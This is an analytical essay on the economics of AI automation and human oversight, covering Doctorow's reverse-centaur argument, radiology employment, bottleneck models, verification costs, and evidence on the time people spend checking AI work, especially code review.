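In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do better. Ten years later, demand for radiologists is up 26% and almost all of them work with AI every day (Dans, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists*). Their average salary was $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). In November 2026, Diagnostic Imaging's *Embracing the Potential of AI in Radiology* still described rising numbers of scans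 and too few staff. The San Francisco Bay Area is also short of 600 imaging technologists, who operate the scanners but don't interpret the images (Jones, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*).

This counts against Hinton's prediction, but it doesn't fully support Doctorow's argument. The salesman in his example wants hospitals to dismiss nine-tenths of their radiologists, and hospitals in general have not done so. Most radiologists seem to use AI as an aid, which is the use Doctorow says investors won't pay for.

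A hospital with more scans than its staff can read may gain from AI without dismissing anyone, provided the software saves time overall. In the Goldman Sachs survey, raising productivity or revenue was a far more common aim for AI than cutting costs. So firms can profit from AI without dismissing people, although investors may be counting on dismissals to justify the largest valuations.

Growing demand for radiologists also doesn't prove that AI reads scans badly, since hospitals may simply be doing more scans. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, says some systems can now write preliminary interpretations, but warns that people can safely delegate a task only if they know enough to recognise the machine's mistakes.

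### Does Doctorow underrate AI?

Daniel Miessler likes the reverse centaur idea and agrees that firms will blame people for AI's mistakes. But in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk* (2025), he says Doctorow doesn't understand what AI can do or how fast it is improving. Miessler expects most of the jobs to disappear permanently, so reverse centaurs would be a stage on the way to full automation. The more sympathetic Effective Altruism Forum review accepts much of what Doctorow says about current AI, but objects that he ignores evidence of steady improvement, such as the growing length of the software tasks that models can complete.

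The critics are right about this. Doctorow calls AI a "word guessing program", but how a program produces its answers doesn't determine how often they are wrong. In the recruitment experiment, applicants whom the AI interviewed were more likely to get and start a job, which is a counterexample, for at least one task, to his claim that AI can't do people's jobs. Models have also improved since he gave his talk in December 2025.

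Better AI would weaken part of his argument and strengthen the rest. Suppose an AI misses 10 tumours in every 1,000 and the overseer catches five of them. A better AI misses only one, but its overseer has stopped paying attention and doesn't catch it. The second overseer does nothing except take the blame, but patients are better off because one tumour goes unnoticed instead of five.

Doctorow's recent comments put less weight on AI's abilities. *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI*, a Jacobin interview, introduces him as saying that worrying about whether AI can do your job is a blind alley. On a podcast with Rozenshtein, Klonick and colleagues (2026), *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, he argued that the investment bubble and the new working arrangements matter more. But he can't drop the question entirely, because if AI could do the work, with or without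 a few overseers, the savings would be real.

AI companies' revenue is some evidence that they are selling more than a story. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. No AI model has made a profit on its own, according to Washington Monthly's review. Anthropic did report an operating profit in the second quarter, but it had an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

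These sales show that customers are willing to pay, but they don't prove that customers benefit. Many firms are still experimenting, and most of the executives in Davenport and Srinivasan's survey had cut staff in anticipation of AI. The revenue figure also includes AI that assists workers as well as AI that replaces them, so it can't show how much of the money comes from replacement.

### Bad for whom?

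Doctorow claims that the arrangement is bad for the worker, lowers quality, and loses the firm money. The first claim can be true without the other two. Amazon's drivers are his example of reverse centaurs, and he doesn't suggest that Amazon loses money by treating them this way. An overseer could similarly have a tedious, stressful job while the firm makes good products at lower cost.

Lower quality doesn't always reduce profit either, because the harm may fall on others. A patient whose tumour goes unnoticed suffers most of it. If the radiologist also takes the blame, the hospital may keep the $10 million it saved. This is a problem for Doctorow's argument, since the more blame the overseer takes, the more of the saving the firm keeps. The protection is rarely complete, because courts can often hold employers liable for their employees' negligence, and customers may leave. But the firm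 can still come out ahead when the harm to others exceeds what it saves.

Doctorow also expects firms to lose because he thinks AI is a bubble. When it bursts, he expects many AI services to close and firms to be unable to rehire the people they dismissed. He expects free models that run on ordinary computers to survive, so firms would not lose AI altogether. But a large price rise could be enough to hurt them. In his radiology example, the hospital's saving disappears if the AI company doubles its price to $20 million, and by then the radiologists it dismissed may be working somewhere else.

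## The case that gains are limited by human steps and arrive late

Many economists accept that AI can do a large part of the work but still expect its gains to be limited or slow. In Doctorow's hospital, for example, the gain would depend on how much radiologist time each X-ray still needed and how long the hospital took to reorganize its work.

### The slow steps set the limit

Suppose a firm automates a share p of a process, measured by the time the work used to take, and that this part becomes s times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

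1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The part of a job that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get. Computer designers call this limit Amdahl's law. If AI takes over 80 hours of a 100-hour job and does that work ten times faster, the job takes 20 + 8 = 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the AI did its part instantly, the 20 hours of human work would remain, and the job would be only five times faster.

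| Share of work automated (p) | That part runs 2 times faster | 10 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

Once AI is fast, a firm gains more by giving it more steps than by making it faster still. If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the overall speedup is 3.6 times. Making the AI instant would raise that to 5 times, while increasing its share of the work to 95% at the same speed would raise it to 6.9 times.

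Labour productivity is output per human hour, so here s is the time people used to spend on the automated work divided by the time they now spend instructing the AI, checking its output and repairing it. If careful checking alone takes half as long as the work once did, s is at most 2, and the firm cannot more than double its output per hour, even if the AI produces its draft in seconds.

In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas gives the example of a software developer who writes code twice as fast with AI but still has to wait for code reviews, attend meetings and coordinate with colleagues. If writing code used to take 40% of the developer's week, the whole job becomes only 25% faster. Imas adds that the other steps may even take longer if the firm hasn't adapted them to the AI's output.

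The formula describes one process at one point in time. A firm can drop steps or run them side by side, and a better AI can take over more of them. The limit of five in the example would then rise, but only after someone had changed the process.

### When one weak step spoils the product

A bad step can do more harm than a slow one, because it can ruin the work done in all the others. The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model of production is named after the rubber seal that failed before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. In the model, the qualities of the steps multiply. Ten steps with a quality of 0.99 each give a product of 0.90. If one step drops to 0.5, the product drops to 0.46, even though the average quality is still 0.94.

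Because the success rates of steps in a chain multiply, automating some steps can also make the remaining human work more valuable. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes the economist David Autor as saying that this happens when automation makes some steps cheaper or more reliable. Suppose a product is worth $1,000 if every step succeeds and nothing otherwise. A worker does one step, and the other steps together succeed half the time. Raising the worker's success rate from 80% to 90% adds $50. If AI raises the combined success rate of the other steps to 90%, the same improvement adds $90.

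This reasoning applies well to people who still perform a step, such as deciding what to build or dealing with a customer. It applies less well to overseers, because their value comes from catching and repairing the AI's mistakes. An overseer who catches and repairs half the errors adds $100 per product if the AI gets 20% of these products wrong, but only $10 if it gets 2% wrong. Better AI therefore does not automatically make checking more valuable, though the firm may still want the overseer if it now makes many more products.

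In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add the worker's time to Kremer's model. Each worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, so when a machine takes over one, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. This "focus" mechanism is one reason workers' total income can rise while AI takes over part of their work. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that measures of how "exposed" a job is to AI, which add up the risk task by task, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

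This mechanism depends on the time AI frees up, and layoffs use up that time. Suppose five people each spend eight hours a week on each of five tasks, and AI takes over three of the tasks completely. If the firm keeps all five people, each has 20 hours a week for each remaining task instead of eight. If it dismisses three, the remaining work fills the other two people's combined 80 hours exactly. The firm saves three salaries, but nobody has extra time to do the work better. If the AI also needs checking, the two people have too little time even for the two remaining tasks.

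Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply similar reasoning to the whole American economy. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, call the steps that hold back output "weak links". How much these matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share c of all costs, output would rise by a factor of

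(1 / (1 − c))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise total output by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti also consider automating half of all paid work, or about a third of the economy. Output then rises by about 19% with σ at 0.3, the value they use in most of the paper (their draft gives 18%). It rises by 50% with σ at 0.5 and more than triples with σ at 0.75. The result depends heavily on σ, which is hard to measure.

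This calculation also holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it leaves out what workers could produce by moving to those tasks. A firm that dismisses the workers AI replaces likewise gives up that output. It has made some steps very cheap but added nobody to the steps that limit its output, so its gain has to come mostly from lower costs. Block's results fit this pattern, since its costs fell after the layoffs while its growth stayed close to the earlier plan.

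Even the lower costs may take time to appear. Jones and Tonetti point out that if firms switch from workers to machines when both cost the same, the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people. By their estimate, productivity on automated tasks in American private business has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than on tasks done by people. Dorsey's expectation that AI tools will keep improving is consistent with this, but it gives a firm little reason to dismiss people before running and checking the AI costs no more than employing them.

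The historical estimate is shaky. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks firms had automated each year, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the 3.6-point gap shrinks to 0.1 points.

### How long will the human steps stay human?

Jones uses the example of computers to show how much weak links can matter. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes him as saying that a desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the person sitting at it is not 100 million times more productive. Jones (2026) explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people still have to decide what to calculate. He expects large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

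Critics mostly accept this logic but expect the weak links to disappear sooner. The blog Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that even Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario puts automation too late. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take bottlenecks.

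Critics of the computer example have a point, because an AI agent can choose some of its own steps, while a desktop computer never chose its own calculations. Each choice people leave to the agent removes a human step. But people have to trust the agent's choices before they stop checking them, so checking may become the human step that limits gains the longest.

### When checking is the weak link

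Three business school economists developed this idea in February 2026. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two costs for every task. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work.) The cost of automating a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing power and knowledge, so it falls quickly as computing power grows. The cost of verifying the result is

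expert's wage × time until the truth comes out / expert's experience

The time it takes to learn whether work is good varies enormously. A programmer learns within milliseconds that code won't compile, but an investor in a start-up may wait years to learn whether the investment was good. Experts can often foresee the outcome sooner, but they also cost more. An expert who judges work twice as fast as another but earns three times as much per hour costs 50% more per judgment.

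A firm automates a task if doing so costs less than the worker's wage, and it verifies the result if that costs less than the most it is willing to pay. These two conditions divide work into four zones.

| Zone | Automating the task | Verifying the result | Likely arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Cheap | Affordable | AI does the work and people check it |
| Runaway Risk Zone | Cheap | Too expensive | AI does the work and nobody checks it properly |
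| Human Artisan Zone | Expensive | Affordable | People do the work and others can judge it |
| Pure Tacit Zone | Expensive | Too expensive | People do the work and others can't easily judge it |

As AI gets cheaper, tasks leave the two human zones. Those that people can check affordably move to the Safe Industrial Zone, and the rest to the Runaway Risk Zone. Catalini and colleagues expect the Runaway Risk Zone to grow, partly because firms that automate junior work stop training the experts who would later do the checking. They also think chatbots, image generators and tools for writing short pieces of code caught on first because people can judge the results in seconds.

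A firm can still profit from leaving AI output unchecked. Suppose using AI instead of a worker saves a firm $100 per task, and proper checking would cost $90. Without checking, errors cause an average of $150 of harm per task, but the firm pays only $30 of it and customers or the public bear the rest. If checking prevents all the harm, the firm makes $10 per task with checking and $70 without, so it skips the checking. Society as a whole gains $10 per task with checking and loses $50 without it.

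This can happen even if managers don't want a scapegoat, as Doctorow supposes they do. If courts or insurers made the firm pay the full $150, it would lose $50 on each unchecked task, so it would choose to check. Catalini and colleagues recommend stricter liability for this reason.

The paper presents a model and does not measure either cost. It also builds part of its conclusion into the model by counting AI work as productive only if somebody can affordably verify it. An unchecked translation is still useful if it is right. If an AI makes very few errors and each one does little damage, a firm can reasonably leave the output unchecked. The Runaway Risk Zone is dangerous only where errors are common or expensive enough to outweigh the savings.

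Firms could also have a second AI do the checking, as Block does with most of its code changes. Catalini and colleagues warn that two similar AIs may share blind spots, so the second approves the first one's mistakes. The worry is sensible, but they assume the size of the effect rather than measure it. They also accept that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are much easier to check than to produce.

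### One check for several steps

People may not need to check every step. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who defines a question, finds data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps as a chain, the data scientist only has to check the draft. A longer chain still needs only one check, but it's more likely to go wrong somewhere.

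Suppose an AI produces a draft in three steps, each check takes ten minutes, and the AI redoes whatever fails a check. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, checking only the draft takes about 12 minutes on average, while checking every step takes about 32. If each step succeeds only half the time, checking only the draft takes 80 minutes and checking every step takes 60. Checking only the draft is faster once each step succeeds more than about 58% of the time.

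This is one reason gains may arrive late and suddenly. Better AI saves only a little time within the old process until it passes the threshold, when the firm can remove checks and reorganise jobs around longer chains of AI steps. Demirer and colleagues also show that a firm may sensibly give AI a step that a person does better, because giving it to the person would interrupt the chain and require another check.

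The weak point is the assumption that a longer chain of AI steps takes no more effort to check. A data scientist who chose the data knows their flaws, while one who sees only the finished report may have to go back to the source to find them. If a bad choice of data leaves no trace in the report, checking only the report takes less time because it misses the error.

Demirer and colleagues found some support for chaining in records of how people use Anthropic's AI. Steps done by AI tend to be next to each other in a workflow, and AI does less of the work where the steps that suit it are scattered among steps that don't. This supports their account of which steps people give to AI, but it doesn't measure how much time or money chaining saves.

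### Why costs come before returns

The productivity J-curve arises because firms retrain people, clean up data and redesign procedures before they see any benefit. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains that productivity statistics include the hours and money firms spend on this work, but mostly don't count the resulting procedures and skills as output.

For example, a firm with 100 workers might make 100 units a year. If ten of them then spend a year redesigning its processes around AI while the other 90 make 90 units, measured output per worker falls by 10%. The next year, all 100 workers use the new processes and make 110 units, so measured productivity rises by 22%. The 10% fall understates what the workers produced because it leaves out the value of the redesign. The 22% rise then overstates the improvement because it includes the return on the redesign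 but not the work that went into it.

The effect was large for earlier technology. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 15.9% above the official level after counting the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software. The working-paper version (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) found that the effects for AI were still "small but growing". Those results predate generative AI.

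Evidence from individual firms comes from American factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combined Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021 with records of business performance. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 28,500 plants and found that only 22.8% used any AI as of 2021.

Factories that used more AI did worse at first. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use, a typical difference between plants, was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity. A second method, meant to isolate cause and effect, produced an estimated loss of about 44%. McElheran and colleagues apply that figure only to businesses on the edge of adopting AI and say it doesn't represent digitally advanced firms. Because the two estimates are so far apart, the study is better evidence of a loss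 than of its size.

The losses also seem to have been real disruption, not just investment that statisticians failed to count. Factories built up stocks of half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut workers. Older plants did worst, and about half of their productivity loss was linked to abandoning management practices that had worked well. These were often "lean" practices, which depend on workers noticing problems and dealing with them on the spot. The study doesn't show that cutting workers caused the losses, but it shows that firms can cut staff for AI and become less productive for a while.

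Early adopters later grew faster on average. Among younger plants, the same difference in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. Among firms of all ages, it was associated with 0.8% growth in employment over four years, while total manufacturing employment fell by 1.5%. But these figures cover only businesses that survived. They omit adopters that lost money and closed, so the average recovery looks better than what an adopter could have expected at the start.

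These factories used AI for jobs such as inspecting products and predicting demand. Language models need less special equipment, so an office might get through the dip faster. But a factory can often measure a defect, while an office may take months to discover that a report was wrong.

### Can the J-curve excuse any failure?

The main objection to the J-curve is that firms can use it to excuse poor results indefinitely, because it is hard to predict from history when the gains should come. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?*, steam took nearly 50 years to raise American productivity growth, and the electric motor and the internal combustion engine took about 25. McElheran and colleagues could not date the turning point even for the factories they studied, because they didn't know when each one adopted AI and their performance data ended in 2022.

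The objection is fair, but it applies more to how people use the J-curve than to the idea itself. A dip counts as investment only if the firm is building something that would raise output later. A firm that dismisses 40 people and leaves its procedures alone has cut its wage bill but built nothing of that kind. Its accounts may even show the opposite pattern, with savings in the first quarter and the cost of mistakes afterwards.

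Block doesn't fit the J-curve well, because its profit before restructuring and legal charges rose straight after the layoffs, with no dip. It had long used its own AI agent, so it may have done some of the learning before the cuts. Firms that cut staff in anticipation of AI, as most in Davenport and Srinivasan's survey did, have fewer people left to do the reorganising.

Demirer and colleagues' threshold suggests a way to test the claim that gains arrive late. A firm that expects late gains can state in advance how reliable the AI must be before people stop checking each step, how many minutes of checking each item should then take, and in which quarter unit cost should fall below its old level. If the AI becomes that reliable and the overseers still spend as long on each item, the firm can no longer explain the delay by saying the AI isn't good enough yet.

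## How much human time it takes to check AI work

Checking is worth paying for only if it costs less than the errors it prevents. Whether it does depends on the overseer's wage, how often the AI is wrong, and what happens when the overseer misses an error.

### The cost of one finished task

When AI does a task and a person checks it, the average cost per task is

AI cost + checking time × wage + error rate × (detection rate × repair cost + missed share × loss per missed error)

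The share of errors missed is 1 minus the detection rate. If a person does the task and nobody checks it, the average cost is the person's pay for the task plus their error rate times the loss per error.

The numbers in this example are invented. A person takes one hour to do a task, earns $40 for it and gets it wrong 3% of the time. The AI costs $2 per task and gets it wrong 10% of the time. An overseer on the same wage checks the result in 15 minutes, which costs $10. Fixing an error takes another hour of work, which costs $40, and a missed error costs the firm $1,000.

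The person working alone costs 40 + 0.03 × 1,000 = $70 per task. If the overseer catches 70% of the AI's errors, the AI route costs

2 + 10 + 0.10 × (0.70 × 40 + 0.30 × 1,000) = $44.80

If the overseer catches only 40%, it costs $73.60 and the saving is gone. The two routes cost the same when the overseer catches about 44%.

| | Cost per task | Human minutes per task | Tasks per human hour |
|---|---|---|---|
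| Person working alone | $70.00 | 60 | 1.0 |
| AI, overseer catches 70% of errors | $44.80 | 19.2 | 3.1 |
| AI, overseer catches 40% of errors | $73.60 | 17.4 | 3.4 |
| AI, nobody checks | $102.00 | 0 | – |

The worse overseer finds fewer errors, so they spend less time on repairs and finish more tasks per hour. A firm that tracks only output per hour would therefore prefer this overseer, even though they lose the firm money.

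The comparison is a bit unfair to the person working alone, since many firms review people's work too. With the same 15-minute check and a 70% detection rate, the person's work would cost $59.84 per task. The AI route would still save about $15, instead of $25.

Checking saves less money as the AI gets more accurate. If the AI gets only 2% of tasks wrong, leaving its work unchecked costs $22 per task. Checking lowers that to $18.56 if the overseer catches 70% of the errors, but raises it to $24.32 if the overseer catches 40%. At an error rate of 1%, a $10 check costs more than it saves even if the overseer catches every error. These thresholds depend on the loss per missed error, so a firm that could lose $100,000 from one mistake should keep checking at much lower error rates.

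The formula leaves out delays, and its checking time has to include time spent on false alarms. It also uses a fixed detection rate, although overseers tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

### Translators who correct machines

Translation companies had people correcting machine translations, a practice called post-editing, long before ChatGPT. In 2010, Mirko Plitt and François Masselot published a test at the software company Autodesk in which they timed 12 translators working into four languages. On average, the translators worked 74% faster when correcting a machine's draft than when translating from scratch, so they needed about 43% less time. Reviewers also found fewer errors in the corrected texts.

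This saving came with no loss of quality, and the software was far weaker than today's. But the translators still needed 57% of the original time. In the invented example, that would be 34 minutes of checking and correcting instead of 15. A firm with 100 translators and a fixed amount of text would still need 57 of them.

The time saved also depends on the language. Gabriele Sarti and colleagues tested translation from English into six languages in 2022 and found that correcting a machine translation was always faster than translating from scratch, but how much faster varied widely.

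Better AI reduces the correction time, but gradually. In a 2024 experiment, the economist Ali Merali gave 300 professional translators language models trained with different amounts of computing power. Each tenfold increase in computing power reduced the time they took by about 12%. By that estimate, a hundredfold increase would reduce it by about 23%.

### Checking only the doubtful cases

A translator who corrects every sentence of an AI translation has to read every sentence, so the work takes at least as long as reading the text. A firm can use less time than that if people check only the cases where the AI is likely to be wrong.

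Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, worked out how much checking this would take in medical audits. Their team at the data company Scale AI had 16 AI systems answer questions about 750 cases from patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system also stated how confident it was in its answer. Answers above a chosen confidence level went straight through, and the rest went to a human reviewer. The share of correct results is then

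share accepted × AI's accuracy on those + share reviewed × reviewer's accuracy

Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own, with GPT-5.4 getting 72.8% of the cases right and Sonnet 5 getting 72.5%. But to reach a target of 76% correct answers, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Over 1,000 audits, GPT-5.4 would need 96 more reviews, or about a third more human work. A firm that chose between the two systems by accuracy alone would miss this difference.

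Checking AI work efficiently depends on how well the AI's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Errors get through if the system is overconfident, and people have to review everything if it reports low confidence in every answer.

The reviewers in this study were hypothetical, and Chatrath and colleagues assumed that they would settle 90% of the cases correctly. Under that assumption, no amount of review could raise the whole system's accuracy above 90%. If real reviewers did worse, they would have to check more cases, or the system might never meet its target. The 76% target is also low for many kinds of work, and a higher one would require more checking.

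### How many agents can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers have a formula for this. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University proposed a measure called fan-out in 2003, meaning the number of robots that one person can run at once:

(time an agent runs unattended + time it needs attention) / time it needs attention

If an agent works alone for 27 minutes and then needs three minutes of a person's time, the fan-out is 30 / 3 = 10. This is a maximum, because it assumes that the agents never need help at the same moment and that the person loses no time remembering what each one was doing.

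Driverless taxis have reached much higher ratios. Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. If all the cars were on the road, the assistants could give each one at most 1.4 minutes of attention per hour. Some cars are always parked or charging, so the ratio of moving cars to assistants is lower.

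Such a service also needs spare staff, because several cars can get stuck at once and a car blocking a street can't wait long for help. Kyle Vogt, who ran the robotaxi business Cruise, said in 2023 that remote staff were assisting its cars 2–4% of the time. By the formula, one person could have covered 25 to 50 cars, but Cruise had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20.

Waymo's assistants are exception handlers, who respond when a car recognises that it needs help, whereas an approver checks every piece of work. For an approver to supervise 43 agents with 15-minute checks, each agent would have to work alone for ten and a half hours at a time, and the approver would have to check all of that work in 15 minutes.

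Fan-out is also a poor measure of productivity, because slow agents can raise it without raising output. If an AI takes 45 minutes per task and checking takes 15, one person can supervise four agents and check four tasks an hour. If the AI takes only five minutes, the fan-out falls to 1.3, but the person still checks four tasks an hour.

### Timing developers with and without AI

Most of the evidence on checking comes from programming, because developers' tools record much of what they do. The best-known experiment used AI models from early 2025, so it is now mainly of historical interest. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports this trial, which was run by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked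 on for an average of five years. They completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to either allow or forbid the use of AI.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast savings of nearly 40%. A firm that asks its staff whether AI saves them time may therefore be told that it does, even when it slows them down.

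The team watched recordings of the developers' screens to see how they spent their time. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. If a task took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, checking would take about 11 of the 119. They also spent time writing prompts and waiting for the AI, but less time writing code themselves than when they worked without it.

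The study's conditions were hard for AI. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict quality standards, and the developers already knew them very well. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code. But a firm that keeps only its most senior developers and has them direct AI on a large, old system faces similar conditions.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial were 18% faster with AI this time, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new developers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

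METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks that stood to gain most from AI were missing from the study. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. The method works worst for developers who run several agents at once, whose jobs are closest to overseeing, because they often did other work while they waited and found it hard to report how long each task had taken.

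In a progress report, METR (2026) interpreted the new data as a sign that recent models speed developers up materially. Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The trial that found a slowdown was under way in March 2025. Both results could be right because the survey asked about value rather than time, but METR itself doubts the size of the reported gains. Its staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between what developers believed and what was measured.

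### More code, longer reviews

Developers usually submit a change to shared software as a "pull request", which a colleague reads before the change becomes part of the product. Two large studies from 2026 measured how this process changed as AI wrote more of the code.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Those who adopted every kind of tool, including agents that work on their own, saved 180% more code changes but worked on only 50% more projects and finished only 30% more releases. The economists estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra code makes up for very little missing human work. Jones and Tonetti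 mostly use a slightly higher value, 0.3, for the whole economy.

Even the 30% may overstate the benefit. Across four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not. The new apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them. The study also covers little of the software that firms write for themselves, where an overseer would often work.

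*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of code, tasks and meetings from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026 to compare firms that adopted AI early with those that adopted it late or never. After firms adopted coding agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But the number of finished tasks and projects did not rise detectably, and the data rule out a gain of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French press report on research with the same finding, reported a 49% increase in review time.

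Review times like these probably include waiting as well as reading, and waiting can grow much faster than the workload. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait is proportional to

ρ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of time that the reviewer is busy. If a reviewer is busy 60% of the time and receives 23% more changes, ρ rises to 74% and the wait almost doubles. If the reviewer was already busy 80% of the time, ρ rises to 98% and the wait becomes about 15 times as long. A firm with slack among its reviewers might hardly notice the extra code, while one that has just dismissed some of them could be in serious trouble.

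Chen and Stratton found no detectable change in employment, so the firms they studied had mostly given AI to their existing staff. The review problem appeared even though these firms had kept their reviewers.

Companies that sell tools to software teams report similar patterns, though some of them also sell products meant to fix the problem. LinearB analysed over 8 million pull requests and found that AI-assisted ones were 2.6 times as large as those people wrote alone. CircleCI, which runs automated tests on code, saw its customers' activity rise by 59%. But for the median team, activity on the main version of the software fell by 7%, according to the publisher O'Reilly. The share of test runs that succeeded dropped to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. *Agentic Code Review*, by the software engineer Addy Osmani, cites data from the analytics firm GitClear showing that daily AI users produced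 about four times as much code as non-users in 2025. Their output had risen only about 12% from a year earlier, and GitClear attributes some of that to better developers being quicker to adopt AI.

AI can do some of the reviewing too. Osmani reports that an agent now takes part in more than one in five code reviews on GitHub. This could shorten the review queue, provided that the reviewing AI doesn't tend to miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the code, and that people don't feel obliged to repeat the review.

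### The work that review times leave out

Reading the finished result is only one part of an overseer's job. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents, and found that they did four kinds of oversight:

- They set limits and gave the agent background information before it started.
- They worked out a plan with the agent.
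- They watched it work and stepped in when it went wrong.
- They reviewed what it had produced.

A firm that measures only the last of these will underestimate checking time in the cost formula. Planning may still be worth the time, since a bad plan is usually quicker to correct than the code based on it.

The developers also found the agents' code difficult to review, and some took shortcuts, such as treating passing the tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. But code can pass every test and still fail in a situation nobody thought to test. If checking times fall, a firm can't tell from the times alone whether its overseers have become more skilled or have stopped reading closely.

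Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did all three researchers, who deliberately chose heavy users at well-resourced organisations. The study describes the work well but can't show how common each habit is. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced users to have more trouble.

### What AI companies report about their own staff

The companies that build AI have early access to the best models and plenty of skilled engineers, so their results should be close to the best anyone can now achieve. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude writes much of that code, while the engineer directs and reviews it. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

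Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026), and that engineers approved it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), released in October by its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Decrypt reported that month that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

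The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more optimistic in November, after it had released four Gemini 4 models in just over a month. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark is weaker evidence than the October report because he made it in an interview about the company's own success, and the article includes no measurements to support it. But AI could have become more helpful since the report's data were collected, or it could have improved the models without saving the engineers much time.

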